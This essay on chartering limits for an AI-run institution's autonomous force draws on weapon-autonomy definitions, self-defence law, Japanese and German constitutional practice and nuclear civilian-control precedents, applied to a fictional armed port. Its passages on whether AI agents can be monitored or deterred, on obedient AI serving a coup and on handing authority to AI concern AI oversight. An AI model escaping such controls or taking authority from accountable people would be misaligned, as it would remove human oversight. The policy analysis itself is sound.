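# How an AI-run institution should limit its own use of autonomous force

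## What a charter has to settle about autonomous force

An AI-run institution is a body in which AI systems make or prepare most operational decisions under some form of human authority. It might be a ministry, a military command or a city administration. Some of these bodies have weapons, which AI increasingly steers. Institutions have always needed rules for the force they control, but they could also rely on the people who carried it out. Officers knew the law, soldiers might refuse an order, and any large use of force required many people. Where software replaces most of those people, the institution has to write the restraint into rules that both its leaders and its machines will follow.

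A charter here means all the binding rules an institution has for itself: its constitution, statutes, directives and contracts, and the written rules for its AI models. Autonomous force means force in which a machine does some or all of the work between finding a target and hitting it. The drafters of a charter for such force must decide what the force is for, who may order it, how much a machine may do alone, which rights hold even during an attack, and who may later change any of this.

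### How far AI has entered defence and government

No state runs wholly on AI, but armed forces already use it to plan operations and find targets. According to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by the research group Forethought, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model Claude reportedly played a part in the United States raid against Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and helped with targeting in the war with Iran. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, its software for intelligence and targeting, a formal programme of record. *Defining Autonomy*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that Ukraine coordinates around 400 types of drone through a battlefield program called Delta, and that drones now fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of that war. It also reports that a typical strike with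 one small drone still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

The Pentagon wants to go much further. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star officer, according to the Reuters report *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* in The Straits Times.

The best-known case in civil government is Albania's AI "minister". On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as minister of state for artificial intelligence in charge of overseeing public procurement (EUISS, 2025). A week later its avatar told parliament that it was "not here to replace people" (Fortune, 2025). Diella's role is narrower than its title suggests. It began as an assistant on the government's online services portal, and Albania will not leave procurement to it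 alone, according to McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*. The opposition still called the appointment unconstitutional. Rama responded to such criticism a year later at the United Nations, as the Kosovo newspaper Zëri reported in *Rama* (2026). He told the General Assembly that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that every decision affecting the public must have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be held accountable. Rama was talking about public services, but naming an accountable person is both harder and more important when the decision is to shoot.

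### The example port

No known institution yet combines an administration run mostly by AI with an armed force controlled by AI, so the worked examples use an invented one. The example port is a fictional coastal city of 400,000 residents with an elected council. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps and act through tools or machines, do most of the administration's work. They schedule ships, issue permits, pay bills and monitor a citywide camera network. For defence, the port has 60 interceptor drones, built to bring down other drones, and 4 armed patrol boats. The cameras matter as much as the weapons because they can be used to track residents as well as to spot incoming drones.

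### Three degrees of weapon autonomy

A charter needs its own definition of a lethal autonomous weapon because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes, no internationally agreed definition exists. The usual starting point is the terms in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which classify weapons by what the human operator still does.

An **autonomous weapon system** is a weapon that, once someone has switched it on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* in the law and policy journal Just Security. A robot vacuum cleaner works in a similar way. Once someone starts it, it finds and removes whatever it detects as dirt, which can include an earring. The Israeli Harpy drone arguably met the definition long before modern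 AI, since it could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s.

An **operator-supervised system** is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement. Drivers have the same role when they let a car steer itself on a motorway but keep a foot near the brake.

A **semi-autonomous weapon system** engages only the targets or specific target groups an operator has selected. A phone camera works similarly when its owner taps a face on the screen and the camera keeps that face in focus as it moves. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives into its target, could lose their data link and still chase the target a person had picked.

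Sources disagree about whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous modern weapon. Just Security points to Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, which can reportedly use AI to find and attack targets without operator control. CSIS also calls the drone fully autonomous, but says nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy". They differ mostly because CSIS uses that phrase for a stricter standard, a machine that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without satellite signals and works out how to strike. A charter should use the lower standard, because a weapon that picks its own targets is dangerous even if it navigates badly.

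The same hardware can fit more than one of these descriptions. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission while an operator supervises, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. Just Security therefore argues that a weapon is autonomous partly because someone chooses to let it act alone. The port's 60 interceptors would be autonomous if the council let them attack anything that crossed the harbour line at night, operator-supervised if an officer watched with a stop button, and semi-autonomous if an officer had to pick each intruder. These cases differ by a software setting, which a charter would leave unregulated if it covered only which drones the port buys.

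The definitions are also vague in places, and a drafter should make them precise before anyone relies on them. The Pentagon's examples of a "specific target group" include a particular formation of enemy tanks. In a Just Security example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. If the formation has scattered by the time the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. In the port, an officer might approve an attack on six boats near the breakwater, which then disperse among the fishing fleet. If the approval still covers those boats, software has to decide which boats in the fleet they are.

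Another gap concerns the software that directs the weapons. CSIS argues that programs that combine sensor feeds, assign targets and decide when to strike are making the selection the directive describes, so the definition should cover them as well as the drone. This argument is persuasive for any institution that runs on AI agents. Suppose an agent in the port's control room reads the cameras, chooses a target and sends its coordinates to an interceptor. Someone could call the agent the "operator" and the drone semi-autonomous, even though no human had chosen the target. The charter can prevent this by stating that only a person can be an operator.

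### Five layers of rules, and who can change them

A limit on force lasts only as long as the layer that holds it. The United States has examples of all five.

Amending the United States Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, so a faction in power can rarely do it alone. The quickest amendment took about a hundred days, in 1971, and the slowest took about two centuries.

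**Statute.** A legislature can change a statute by ordinary vote, which usually takes months or years. Forethought observes that Congress passes fewer bills than it used to, but that it has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year, and that provisions are easier to add to those. In practice, this gives Congress one good opportunity a year to change a statute.

**Executive directive.** The head of a department, or a deputy, can change a directive with a signature. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). Forethought warns that this directive is the only instrument governing autonomous weapons in the United States, and that the government could rescind it at any point. The directive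 also applies only to the Department of Defense's own organisations (*DoDD 3000.09, "Autonomy in weapon systems"*), so it would not cover a police force with the same drones.

A buyer and a supplier can amend a contract whenever both agree, and a government customer can often end one by itself. The June memorandum orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). Small Wars Journal describes a narrower trigger, a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policy, with waivers of up to a year. A limit that exists only in a contract therefore depends on the supplier's ability to do without the customer.

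**Model rules.** AI companies write documents that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) objects that the company can revise these rules alone, on a schedule the public neither sets nor sees. In an interview quoted in the newsletter Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that representative governments could have input into the document for Claude, but added that today's legislative process is too slow for it. Model rules also differ from the other layers in that they work only as far as the training succeeds.

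When a slow layer stalls, officials turn to a faster one, as in the current plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new combatant command needs authorisation by statute. But National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create the command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, though the special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. The second reading looks stronger, since it cites the provision and the precedent of Space Command in 2019. The memo that Vincent obtained sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin work, and states that if Congress passes nothing, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

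For the port, the layers might look like this. All the rules and times are invented.

| Layer | A rule it might hold | Who can change it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | No armed drones against residents | Residents, by referendum | About a year |
| Statute | Only named officers may release the interceptors | A majority of the council | One to three months |
| Executive directive | An officer confirms each interception at night | The head of the administration | A day |
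| Contract | The AI supplier keeps no camera footage | Both parties; either may end the contract | Weeks |
| Model rules | AI agents refuse to track a person without a court order | The supplier | The next model update |

Changing the prohibition should require a referendum, but technical settings should be easier to change. Technical details go out of date, and a city that needs a referendum to adjust a radar threshold will start ignoring its own constitution. The terms on which the prohibition depends should be about as hard to change as the prohibition itself, because the referendum protects very little if the head of the administration can redefine "armed drone" in an afternoon.

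### What limits cost, and what their absence costs

Suppose 40 attack drones approach the port's fuel depot at 50 metres a second, and cameras detect them 10 kilometres away, 200 seconds before they arrive. If one officer must approve each interception and each approval takes ten seconds, the officer can approve only 20, and the other 20 drones reach the depot. A rule that lets the interceptors act alone might save everyone near it. CSIS argues strongly for autonomy, writing that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from every engagement. It also warns that keeping people at the front puts lives at risk. After Iran's defenders brought down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel.

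Now suppose there is no attack. The head of the administration has lost the council's confidence and orders the same drones to clear the square in front of the council chamber, while the AI agents use the cameras to list who came. Human officers might refuse or delay. Forethought counts such refusals among the real checks on government and expects them to disappear as AI takes over the work. Making the AI more obedient does not reduce the danger, because an obedient system would also serve someone staging a coup.

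The two harms are hard to weigh against each other because the depot burns within minutes and everyone sees it, whereas residents may lose their rights gradually and find out only when they can no longer vote to restore them. But some rules that protect residents hamper defense more than others. Requiring an officer's approval for each shot delays the response to an attack by seconds, while forbidding the use of interceptors against a crowd doesn't hinder their use against drones coming in from the sea. Forethought concedes that some rules would slow the adoption of AI, and prefers safeguards that add protection without much loss of capability. A drafter should use all the safeguards of that kind before adopting rules that delay defense.

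### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about a broader version of this problem. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI systems far more capable than people. It also recalled Amodei's remarks that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary to defend democracy. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had written days earlier that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, OpenAI head Sam Altman called a cure for cancer in exchange for all human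 control "a terrible sales pitch".

Dean Ball of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, explained how a handover of control to AI could happen without anyone wanting it. If people only slow a company down, its owners have a strong incentive to give up control, and competition pushes other companies to do the same. Ball's example is commercial, but a navy that loses engagements because its officers take ten seconds to decide is under the same pressure.

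Amodei replied on 25 November in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprinted in full. Amodei called turning governance over to AI "a terrible idea" and wrote that people should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination "at the altar of efficiency or security". Amodei treated letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug, as a separate matter and had mixed views on it. Amodei also pointed out that Anthropic had risked its future by refusing to let its existing models be used in autonomous weapons. Williams (2026) doubts Amodei's denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, arguing that support for a handover is a fair inference from Amodei's own writing and from plainer statements by other Anthropic leaders. *Obsolete* objects that a democratic process would have started by asking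 whether to build such systems at all.

The distinction between governing and doing a task is useful to someone drafting a charter, but it is hardest to apply to armed force. Shooting down a drone that is diving at a port's fuel depot is a task, while deciding that a line of unlit boats outside the harbour amounts to an attack is governing, even if the port's software does both in the same second with the same cameras.

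## Defining defence: what force may be used for

The charter's definition of defence determines whether a line of unlit boats outside a harbour counts as an attack. Governments tend to describe their own wars as defensive, so the word alone restrains very little. A drafter can learn more from the international law of self-defence and from the constitutions of Japan and Germany. Both constitutions confine the armed forces to defence, and governments in both countries have since wanted to use them for more.

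### Self-defence under the UN Charter

The United Nations Charter, the UN's founding treaty, forbids states to use force against each other. Article 51 contains the main exception, an "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence" against an armed attack, as quoted in Just Security's *The United Nations in Hindsight*. Self-defence is individual when a state protects itself and collective when it helps another state under attack. The right lasts only until the Security Council has done what is needed to restore peace. A city is not a state, so it has no Article 51 right, but its own charter can adopt the tests that lawyers apply to the article.

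Two of the tests go back to 1837, when British forces destroyed the Caroline, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. In the definition quoted by the legal journal JUSTICE (2026), necessity means that a state may use force only when it has no other means of redress, and proportionality means that the force may not exceed, in manner or aim, the need that provoked it. *The Best Available Self-Defense* (Khachatryan, 2026) adds immediacy, which means that once an attack has ended, a state may not use force again unless there is a new one. If jamming would bring down a drone heading for the example port, necessity rules out sinking the ship that launched it. If one boat of six opens fire, proportionality probably rules out firing on the other five.

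States disagree about when the right begins. The strictest reading requires a state to wait for an actual attack, which the law blog Völkerrechtsblog says many consider too rigid, since few states would wait to be attacked first. A looser reading allows force when an attack is clearly about to happen. The British Attorney General told the House of Lords in 2004 that successive governments had held this view, according to JUSTICE. Some governments also claim a right to act against threats that have not yet materialised, but most states consider this unlawful, according to Dawn's *The use of force and international law*. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, arguing that Iraq had designed it to make atomic bombs for use against Israel, and the Security Council condemned the attack. Dawn classes the strike as pre-emptive, meaning aimed at an imminent attack, but a reactor that had not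 yet produced a bomb looks more like a threat that had not yet materialised.

The war that began on 28 February 2026 brought the same disagreement back to the Council. The United States and Israel opened it with close to 900 strikes in twelve hours, which American officials justified as anticipatory self-defence against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran also invoked Article 51. Khachatryan argues that the American claim had no basis in the UN Charter and that Iran's first replies, against Israeli and American forces, were lawful. But Iran then hit a gas complex in Abu Dhabi and a hotel in Dubai, although the United Arab Emirates had not attacked it. The International Court of Justice requires a state to identify the specific attack it is answering and to show how its target is connected to that attack. Khachatryan also classes the American bombing of 7 July, which followed Iranian strikes on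 three tankers during a ceasefire, as a reprisal. A reprisal answers a wrong that is already complete, and international law prohibits armed reprisals.

These are one scholar's conclusions, and the United States filed its own Article 51 letter. Still, the war supports the complaint that nobody was in a position to judge. The Security Council is supposed to judge claims of self-defence, but the United States can veto its decisions, and in its resolution of 11 March the Council told Iran to stop attacking its neighbours without mentioning the strikes of 28 February. An institution that copies the tests of Article 51 into its charter should also name someone to apply them who did not order the attack.

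### Japan: the same words, a wider meaning

Japan promulgated its constitution, drafted under the American-led occupation, in November 1946. Article 9, which has never been amended, has two paragraphs. The first renounces war and the threat or use of force to settle international disputes. The second rules out an army, a navy, an air force and any other "war potential" (quoted in Sakaiya, 2026, *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era*).

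Japan established the Self-Defense Forces in 1954, although on a plain reading Article 9 of its constitution forbids an army. The government argues that Article 9 cannot require the state to let its people be killed, because the preamble recognises a right to live in peace and Article 13 a right to life. From this, successive governments derived three conditions for using force, which the defence white paper *Defense of Japan 2012* (2012) still listed: an imminent and illegitimate act of aggression against Japan, no other appropriate means of dealing with it, and no more force than the minimum necessary. The same minimum limited which weapons Japan could own. According to *Fundamental Concepts of National Defense* (2014), intercontinental missiles, long-range strategic bombers and attack aircraft carriers are always excluded, while other weapons are allowed unless they push Japan's total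 strength over the limit.

In July 2014 the cabinet of Shinzo Abe changed the first condition. Its *Cabinet Decision on Development of Seamless Security Legislation to Ensure Japan's Survival* (2014) argues that even an attack on another country could threaten Japan's survival. Japan may therefore use force when someone attacks a country with which it has close relations, if the attack threatens Japan's survival and poses a clear danger of overturning its people's basic rights. This permitted collective self-defence, which the earlier reading had ruled out. The cabinet kept the other two conditions and promised that such operations would "in principle" need prior approval from the Diet, Japan's parliament.

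The Diet passed the accompanying laws in September 2015, after more than 200 hours of debate. The laws left the most important judgement, whether a situation threatens Japan's survival, with the cabinet. The Foreign Ministry's *Japan's Security Policy* (2026) confirms that the government decides this by "comprehensive consideration of all available information". The government therefore judges whether this strict-sounding condition on its own use of force is met.

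The next extension was to strikes on enemy territory. Japan's National Defense Strategy of 2022, reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2022), announced "counterstrike capabilities", meaning long-range weapons to hit an opponent that has begun firing missiles at Japan. The strategy relies on a 1956 government statement that Japan may hit missile bases if it has no other means of defence. For 66 years, governments accepted this in theory but chose not to buy the weapons. Institute of Geoeconomics' *Significance and Challenges of Possessing the Counterstrike Capability* notes that, until the change, people had understood such weapons to fall outside the defence-only policy that the government says it has kept. The strategy still rules out striking before an armed attack has occurred.

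Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants to amend the text. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) alone won two-thirds of the lower house in February 2026, but an amendment also needs two-thirds of the upper house, where the coalition has no majority, and then a referendum. The LDP would keep Article 9 and add a mention of the Self-Defense Forces, while its coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, would delete the ban on war potential, according to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026). The forces keep changing without an amendment. Japan is adapting two large ships to carry fighter jets and giving its ground units missiles with a range of up to 1,000 kilometres, according to Report's *Japan's coalition opens talks on constitutional status of armed forces* (2026). UA.News' *Japan’s ruling parties begin security document update talks*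 reports that the government expects to approve new security documents this month and plans an AI-based decision-making system for the headquarters that runs joint operations.

Article 9 still constrains Japan. In March 2026 Prime Minister Takaichi, who wants to change the article, reportedly told President Trump that constitutional limits prevented Japan from sending forces to help secure the Strait of Hormuz (ANU Japan Institute's *Defining a ‘normal’ country*). But part of the article's strength came from politics. The small party Komeito acted as a pacifist check on the LDP for nearly three decades and left the coalition in October 2025, according to University of Navarra's *Komeito’s exit and the future of Japanese pacifism* (2026).

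### Germany: a wider purpose, but with a vote

Article 26 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, makes acts committed "with intent to disturb the peaceful relations between nations" unconstitutional, especially preparing a war of aggression, and requires the state to criminalise them. Article 87a lets the federation establish armed forces for defence. It may use them for other purposes "only to the extent expressly permitted by this Basic Law", in the translation published by the school Altes Kurfürstliches Gymnasium Bensheim. For example, the same article lets them support the police in a domestic emergency that threatens the state's existence or its democratic order.

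The purposes allowed under this text also widened, though it looks tighter than Japan's. In the early 1990s the government sent soldiers to Somalia, to the Adriatic to monitor an embargo, and on flights over Bosnia. None of this was defence of Germany, and two parliamentary groups took the government to court. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Press Release No. 29/1994 of 12 July 1994* (1994) summarises the resulting compromise. The judges held that the missions were lawful, because Article 24 lets Germany join systems of collective security and therefore take on the duties that come with them. But they also required the government to get approval for every armed deployment from the Bundestag, the federal parliament, by a simple majority. Approval has to come first except in an emergency, according to the summary in German History in Documents and Images' *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments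 of the Bundeswehr (July 12, 1994)*. No article of the Basic Law spells out this vote, and the judges derived it from the constitution's treatment of the armed forces as a whole.

A later case tested the rule on unarmed aircraft. Between February and April 2003, as the United States prepared for and began its invasion of Iraq, NATO flew AWACS radar planes over Turkey to watch for Iraqi attacks. Germans made up about a third of the crews. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder called the flights routine and refused to ask for a vote, and an opposition motion demanding one failed 303 to 274. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008) found that the government had violated parliament's rights. The Bundestag must vote whenever there is a "concrete expectation" that soldiers will be involved in armed conflict, and courts can fully review whether that expectation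 exists. The planes could direct fighter aircraft and exchange data with Patriot air-defence missiles, so they could have become part of an attack without firing anything. The port's camera network could likewise become part of an attack through its links to the port's interceptors.

The vote is still used regularly. In November 2026 the Bundestag extended Germany's part in Sea Guardian, a NATO operation in the Mediterranean, by a year. Deutscher Bundestag's *Fortsetzung des Einsatzes „Sea Guardian“ im Mittelmeer beschlossen* (2026) describes the government's request, which cut the maximum force from 550 soldiers to 440, defined the sea area and set an end date. Ships may enter a country's territorial waters only with its consent. If the country is outside NATO, entry also requires a decision by NATO's council and another Bundestag vote.

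### Why the vote lasted longer than the definition

In both Germany and Japan, "defence" came to cover missions that earlier governments had ruled out or at least avoided. Germany's lasting limit was the requirement for a parliamentary vote, which anyone can check, even if the government argues for decades about whether a mission is defensive. The German rule also gave the opposition standing to sue and gave judges the final say on when a vote is required, whereas in Japan the cabinet itself announced the new reading of Article 9. German mandates expire, so the government must justify a mission again each year, while a Japanese reinterpretation stays in force until another cabinet changes it.

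The German model has weaknesses that matter more for autonomous force. A parliamentary majority usually supports its own government, as the failed motion of 2003 shows, so the vote creates a public record and a deadline more reliably than it blocks a deployment. The judges also refused to stop the flights while they were under way, and ruled long after they had ended. Review that slow could not stop an engagement between drones, which might last three minutes.

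A more serious problem is that German law ties the vote to the involvement and number of soldiers. The 2005 act that regulates the vote defines a deployment as one in which soldiers "are involved in armed operations", and allows a simplified procedure for minor deployments, defined partly by their small number of soldiers. Five soldiers supervising 500 drones from a base at home would count as a small contingent. Lawyers could argue that those five are involved in whatever the drones do, and that a force of this size is not minor, but a new charter should not depend on that argument. It should base the requirement for a vote on the force that machines can deliver, and its mandates should cap the number of armed drones and the area in which they may fly.

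### Three ways to draft the clause

A charter can list the purposes for which force is allowed, as Article 87a does, so that anything the drafters forgot stays forbidden. The hard part is then defining those purposes, and AI makes "defence" harder to define because it produces forecasts of attacks. Suppose 10,000 groups of boats pass the port in a year and 10 of them intend to attack. The port's software detects all 10, but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, which is about 100. Although the software is right about 99 percent of the groups, a commander who treated every alarm as an imminent attack would fire on about ten innocent groups for each hostile one. A stricter alarm threshold would spare some innocent groups but miss some attackers.

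Even an excellent forecast describes what someone will probably do, and people change their minds. The charter can let a forecast trigger anything short of force, such as waking the officer on duty, warning ships or launching interceptors to patrol the harbour. It should allow force only in response to an act that cameras can record and a court can later examine, such as a launch or a shot.

A charter can instead list forbidden acts, such as aggression, first strikes or reprisals. Prohibitions are easier to apply than purposes, and Japan's ban on striking first has outlasted several reinterpretations. But a list covers only the acts its drafters foresaw. A rule against firing outside the port's waters would not stop an AI agent from breaking into the attackers' computers and crashing their drones, or from disabling a power station that supplies them. *Action with Respect to Threats to the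 Peace*, part of a commentary on the UN Charter, includes cyber-attacks in its discussion of forms of armed attack, alongside invasion and blockade. A counter-attack through a network may therefore well count as force.

The tests of self-defence are particularly hard to meet online. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so the machine sending hostile commands to the port might belong to a hospital abroad. An agent that struck back within a second would not have had time to link its target to the attack, as the International Court of Justice requires. If it struck back an hour after the intrusion ended, that would be a reprisal. The port's agents should be free to block traffic and disconnect the port's own systems, but the charter should treat damage to anyone else's computers as a use of force, subject to the same conditions as a missile strike.

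The last option is to limit the equipment. Outsiders can count ships and measure missiles, but they have good reason to discount promises. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) observes that a country's leaders change, and so do the aims of those who stay. But few weapons are purely defensive. Japan's Ministry of Defense presents long-range missiles as a way to stop an invasion fleet from a safe distance, and the country's 2022 strategy relies on the same class of missile to hit bases on an opponent's soil. Japan also excludes attack aircraft carriers, but it is adapting ships to carry fighters, and these are permitted only if they do not count as attack carriers.

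A defensive drone can differ from an offensive one only in its software. An interceptor that finds and rams a flying drone can ram a boat, a fuel truck or a person once someone changes the list of targets it recognises. An equipment limit therefore has to cover targeting software too, as CSIS proposes for weapon definitions. Otherwise, the port could turn its 60 permitted interceptors into a strike force with a software update. Hardware limits, such as a battery too small for a long flight, are harder to undo, and weapons built so that they cannot attack at all would go further. But a short range helps only if the charter also covers transport, since one of the port's four patrol boats could carry the drones closer to a target.

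### May the port hit a launch site 30 kilometres out?

Suppose a hostile group anchors a barge 30 kilometres outside the port's waters and launches 40 drones from it, with another 40 on deck. At 50 metres a second, the drones need ten minutes to reach the port's boundary. Whether the port may strike depends on when it wants to do so, and the answer differs for each kind of clause.

| Moment | "Force only to defend the port" | "No first strike" | Interceptors too short-ranged to reach the barge |
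|---|---|---|---|
| The crew is loading drones, and software predicts an attack tonight | Depends on who interprets "defend" | Forbidden | Impossible |
| The first 40 are in the air and the crew is preparing the rest | Allowed, if nothing else will stop the attack | Allowed | Impossible |
| The attack ended an hour ago and the barge is leaving | Open to argument | Not covered, unless the charter also bans reprisals | Impossible |

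The equipment limit is the clearest rule for the second case, where a strike on the barge might save the fuel depot, but it has the worst result. That case meets the tests of Article 51 and resembles the one the Japanese government described in 1956. But whether the strike is necessary depends on the port's own choices. If an officer has to approve each interception, the port can stop only 20 of the 40 drones, and a strike on the barge looks unavoidable. If the interceptors could stop all 40 over the water by acting on their own under supervision, the port should have to use them that way before it attacks anything outside its waters.

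If the launch site is on a neighbouring country's coast, however, the charter should leave the decision to strike it to the national government. *Self-defence and non-state actors* (Tsagourias, 2025) argues that the right of self-defence should follow from the fact of an armed attack, because approaches that depend on the host state's responsibility often leave the victim without an effective defence. That argument is reasonable for a state, but a city that bombs a foreign beach may start a war for a whole country that never voted on it.

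A workable clause for the port would combine a narrow purpose with a few prohibitions and a vote:

The port may use armed force only to stop an armed attack on people, ships or installations in its territory or waters, and only while the attack is under way. A forecast of an attack does not permit force. Damaging another party's computers counts as armed force. The port may strike outside its waters only at the source of the attack, and only if no defence inside its waters can stop the attack. A strike on another state's territory also requires an order from the national government. Armed drones may leave the port's waters only under a council mandate that states their number, their area and an end date no more than one year away.

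Under this clause, the port may hit the barge once the first drones are in the air, if the council has voted for such a mandate in advance. It may not hit the barge an hour earlier, even if the forecast is correct, so some of the first 40 drones might get through. The port can use that hour to move ships away from the depot, clear the quays and put every interceptor in the air.

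## Deciding who may order force: lessons from civilian control of earlier weapons

The port's clause specifies when its weapons may fire, but someone still has to judge that an attack is under way and give the order. If the head of the administration can do that alone, the clause protects residents only as long as that person interprets it honestly. Armed forces have long dealt with this problem through civilian control, under which they answer to political authorities who are outside the military and accountable to the public. Nuclear weapons are the fullest precedent because one order could kill millions of people and, as with autonomous weapons, only a few people were needed to carry it out.

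### Why soldiers obey, and whether machines would

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) is the classic account of how civilians can control an army. Huntington wanted civilians to decide what to fight for and officers to decide how to fight, with neither interfering with the other. He preferred this to filling the army with a government's political allies, which makes it loyal to one faction. He thought officers with their own schools, expertise and code of honour would come to regard politics as unprofessional and stay out of it. This arrangement depends on a clear line between political ends and military means, which is often missing. For example, in 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who had publicly pressed to carry the Korean War into China. MacArthur saw expanding the war as the way to win it, but Truman thought it risked a world war.

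Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) compares civilians to an employer who has hired a specialist and cannot watch everything the specialist does. Officers share many of the government's aims but also have their own, and they can "shirk" by dragging their feet, leaking plans or exaggerating what an operation would cost. Whether they do depends on how much they disagree with the order, how likely civilians are to notice and how harshly civilians would punish them. Suppose an officer values getting their own way at 10 points and would lose 40 if caught. The officer would shirk if the chance of detection were 20 percent, an expected loss of 8 points, but obey if it were 30 percent, an expected loss of 12.

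Little of Huntington's mechanism applies to machines. An AI agent has no career to protect and no fellow officers whose contempt it fears. A supplier can train a model to respect the law, which is a rough substitute for a professional code, but an administrator can replace that model in an afternoon. An officer corps takes decades to build, so a leader cannot replace it that quickly. Huntington's bargain would also let the software choose targets in the port, because the software is the expert there.

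Feaver's account applies better, but only in its treatment of monitoring, not punishment. The port can record every command its agents issue, which makes them much easier to monitor than officers, even if no human could read all the records. It can also retrain or delete an agent that misbehaves, but it has no good reason to expect this to deter the agent beforehand. If punishment doesn't deter agents, the port has to detect a bad order before the shot, so someone must approve the order or a lock must block it.

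Both theories were written about soldiers who might disobey civilians. When machines obey every order, the danger comes instead from the civilians who give the orders, and the history of nuclear weapons is more useful than either theory for understanding that danger.

### Who held the bomb

In October 1945, the War Department backed a bill that would have allowed serving officers to run America's new atomic agency. Many scientists who had built the bomb objected, fearing military secrecy and military control of research. They formed the group that became the Federation of American Scientists, lobbied Congress and supported a rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon. According to a history published by ICAAD, politicians, military planners and scientists debated intensively for months before Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. Forethought cites the scientists as a model for AI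 researchers who want a say in how governments use their work.

The Act gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission control of the whole programme. But the director of the commission's Division of Military Application had to be a member of the armed forces, according to the text in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946). An executive order reproduced by PocketLaw transferred "all atomic weapons and parts thereof" to the commission at the end of the year, while the Air Force had the bombers.

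The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did not say who could order a nuclear attack. It let the president tell the Atomic Energy Commission to hand over weapons to the military for whatever use the president thought national defence required. *The President and the Bomb* notes that people often cite this passage as the legal basis for the president's power to launch, although it deals with who physically holds the weapons.

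Custody was a real check for a few years, partly because early bombs had removable nuclear cores, which the commission could keep while the military stored the rest. In 1948 Truman refused a military request to take over the stockpile, but in 1951, during the Korean War, he released nine cores to the Air Force. Eisenhower then dispersed many more weapons to bases so they would be ready in a crisis. By the late 1950s new designs had the core sealed inside, so the commission could no longer keep it separately. Lyndon Johnson handed over the remaining finished weapons in 1967.

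Presidents could do all this under the delivery clause, without asking Congress to abandon civilian custody. A drafter should therefore be wary of separating weapons from their users if the same leader can end the separation. A redesign can also remove the check. If the port's charter had a civilian office lock up the interceptors' batteries, the next model might have a built-in battery.

### Always and never

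Once the armed forces held nuclear weapons, the government wanted them always to work when the president ordered their use, because an enemy might otherwise risk a first strike. It also wanted them never to work without that order, whether through an accident, a theft or an officer acting alone. These goals conflict because any lock added to prevent unauthorized use can also jam when the president gives a real order. Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in an earlier book, *Guarding the Guardians* (1992).

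A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents it from being armed until someone enters the code. President Kennedy ordered these locks in June 1962 for American weapons kept with NATO forces in Europe, after members of Congress had toured bases where a lone American sentry guarded bombs already loaded on allied aircraft. Later versions disabled the weapon after a few wrong guesses. The Navy kept the locks off its submarine missiles for decades, because a submarine that had lost contact with Washington could not have received the code. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote that Strategic Air Command had set the unlock code of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the lock could never delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, the people responsible for making sure the missiles could launch when ordered had quietly disabled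 a safeguard against unauthorized launch.

The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The crew of a second centre normally has to agree, and other crews in the squadron can block a launch they believe is unauthorised.

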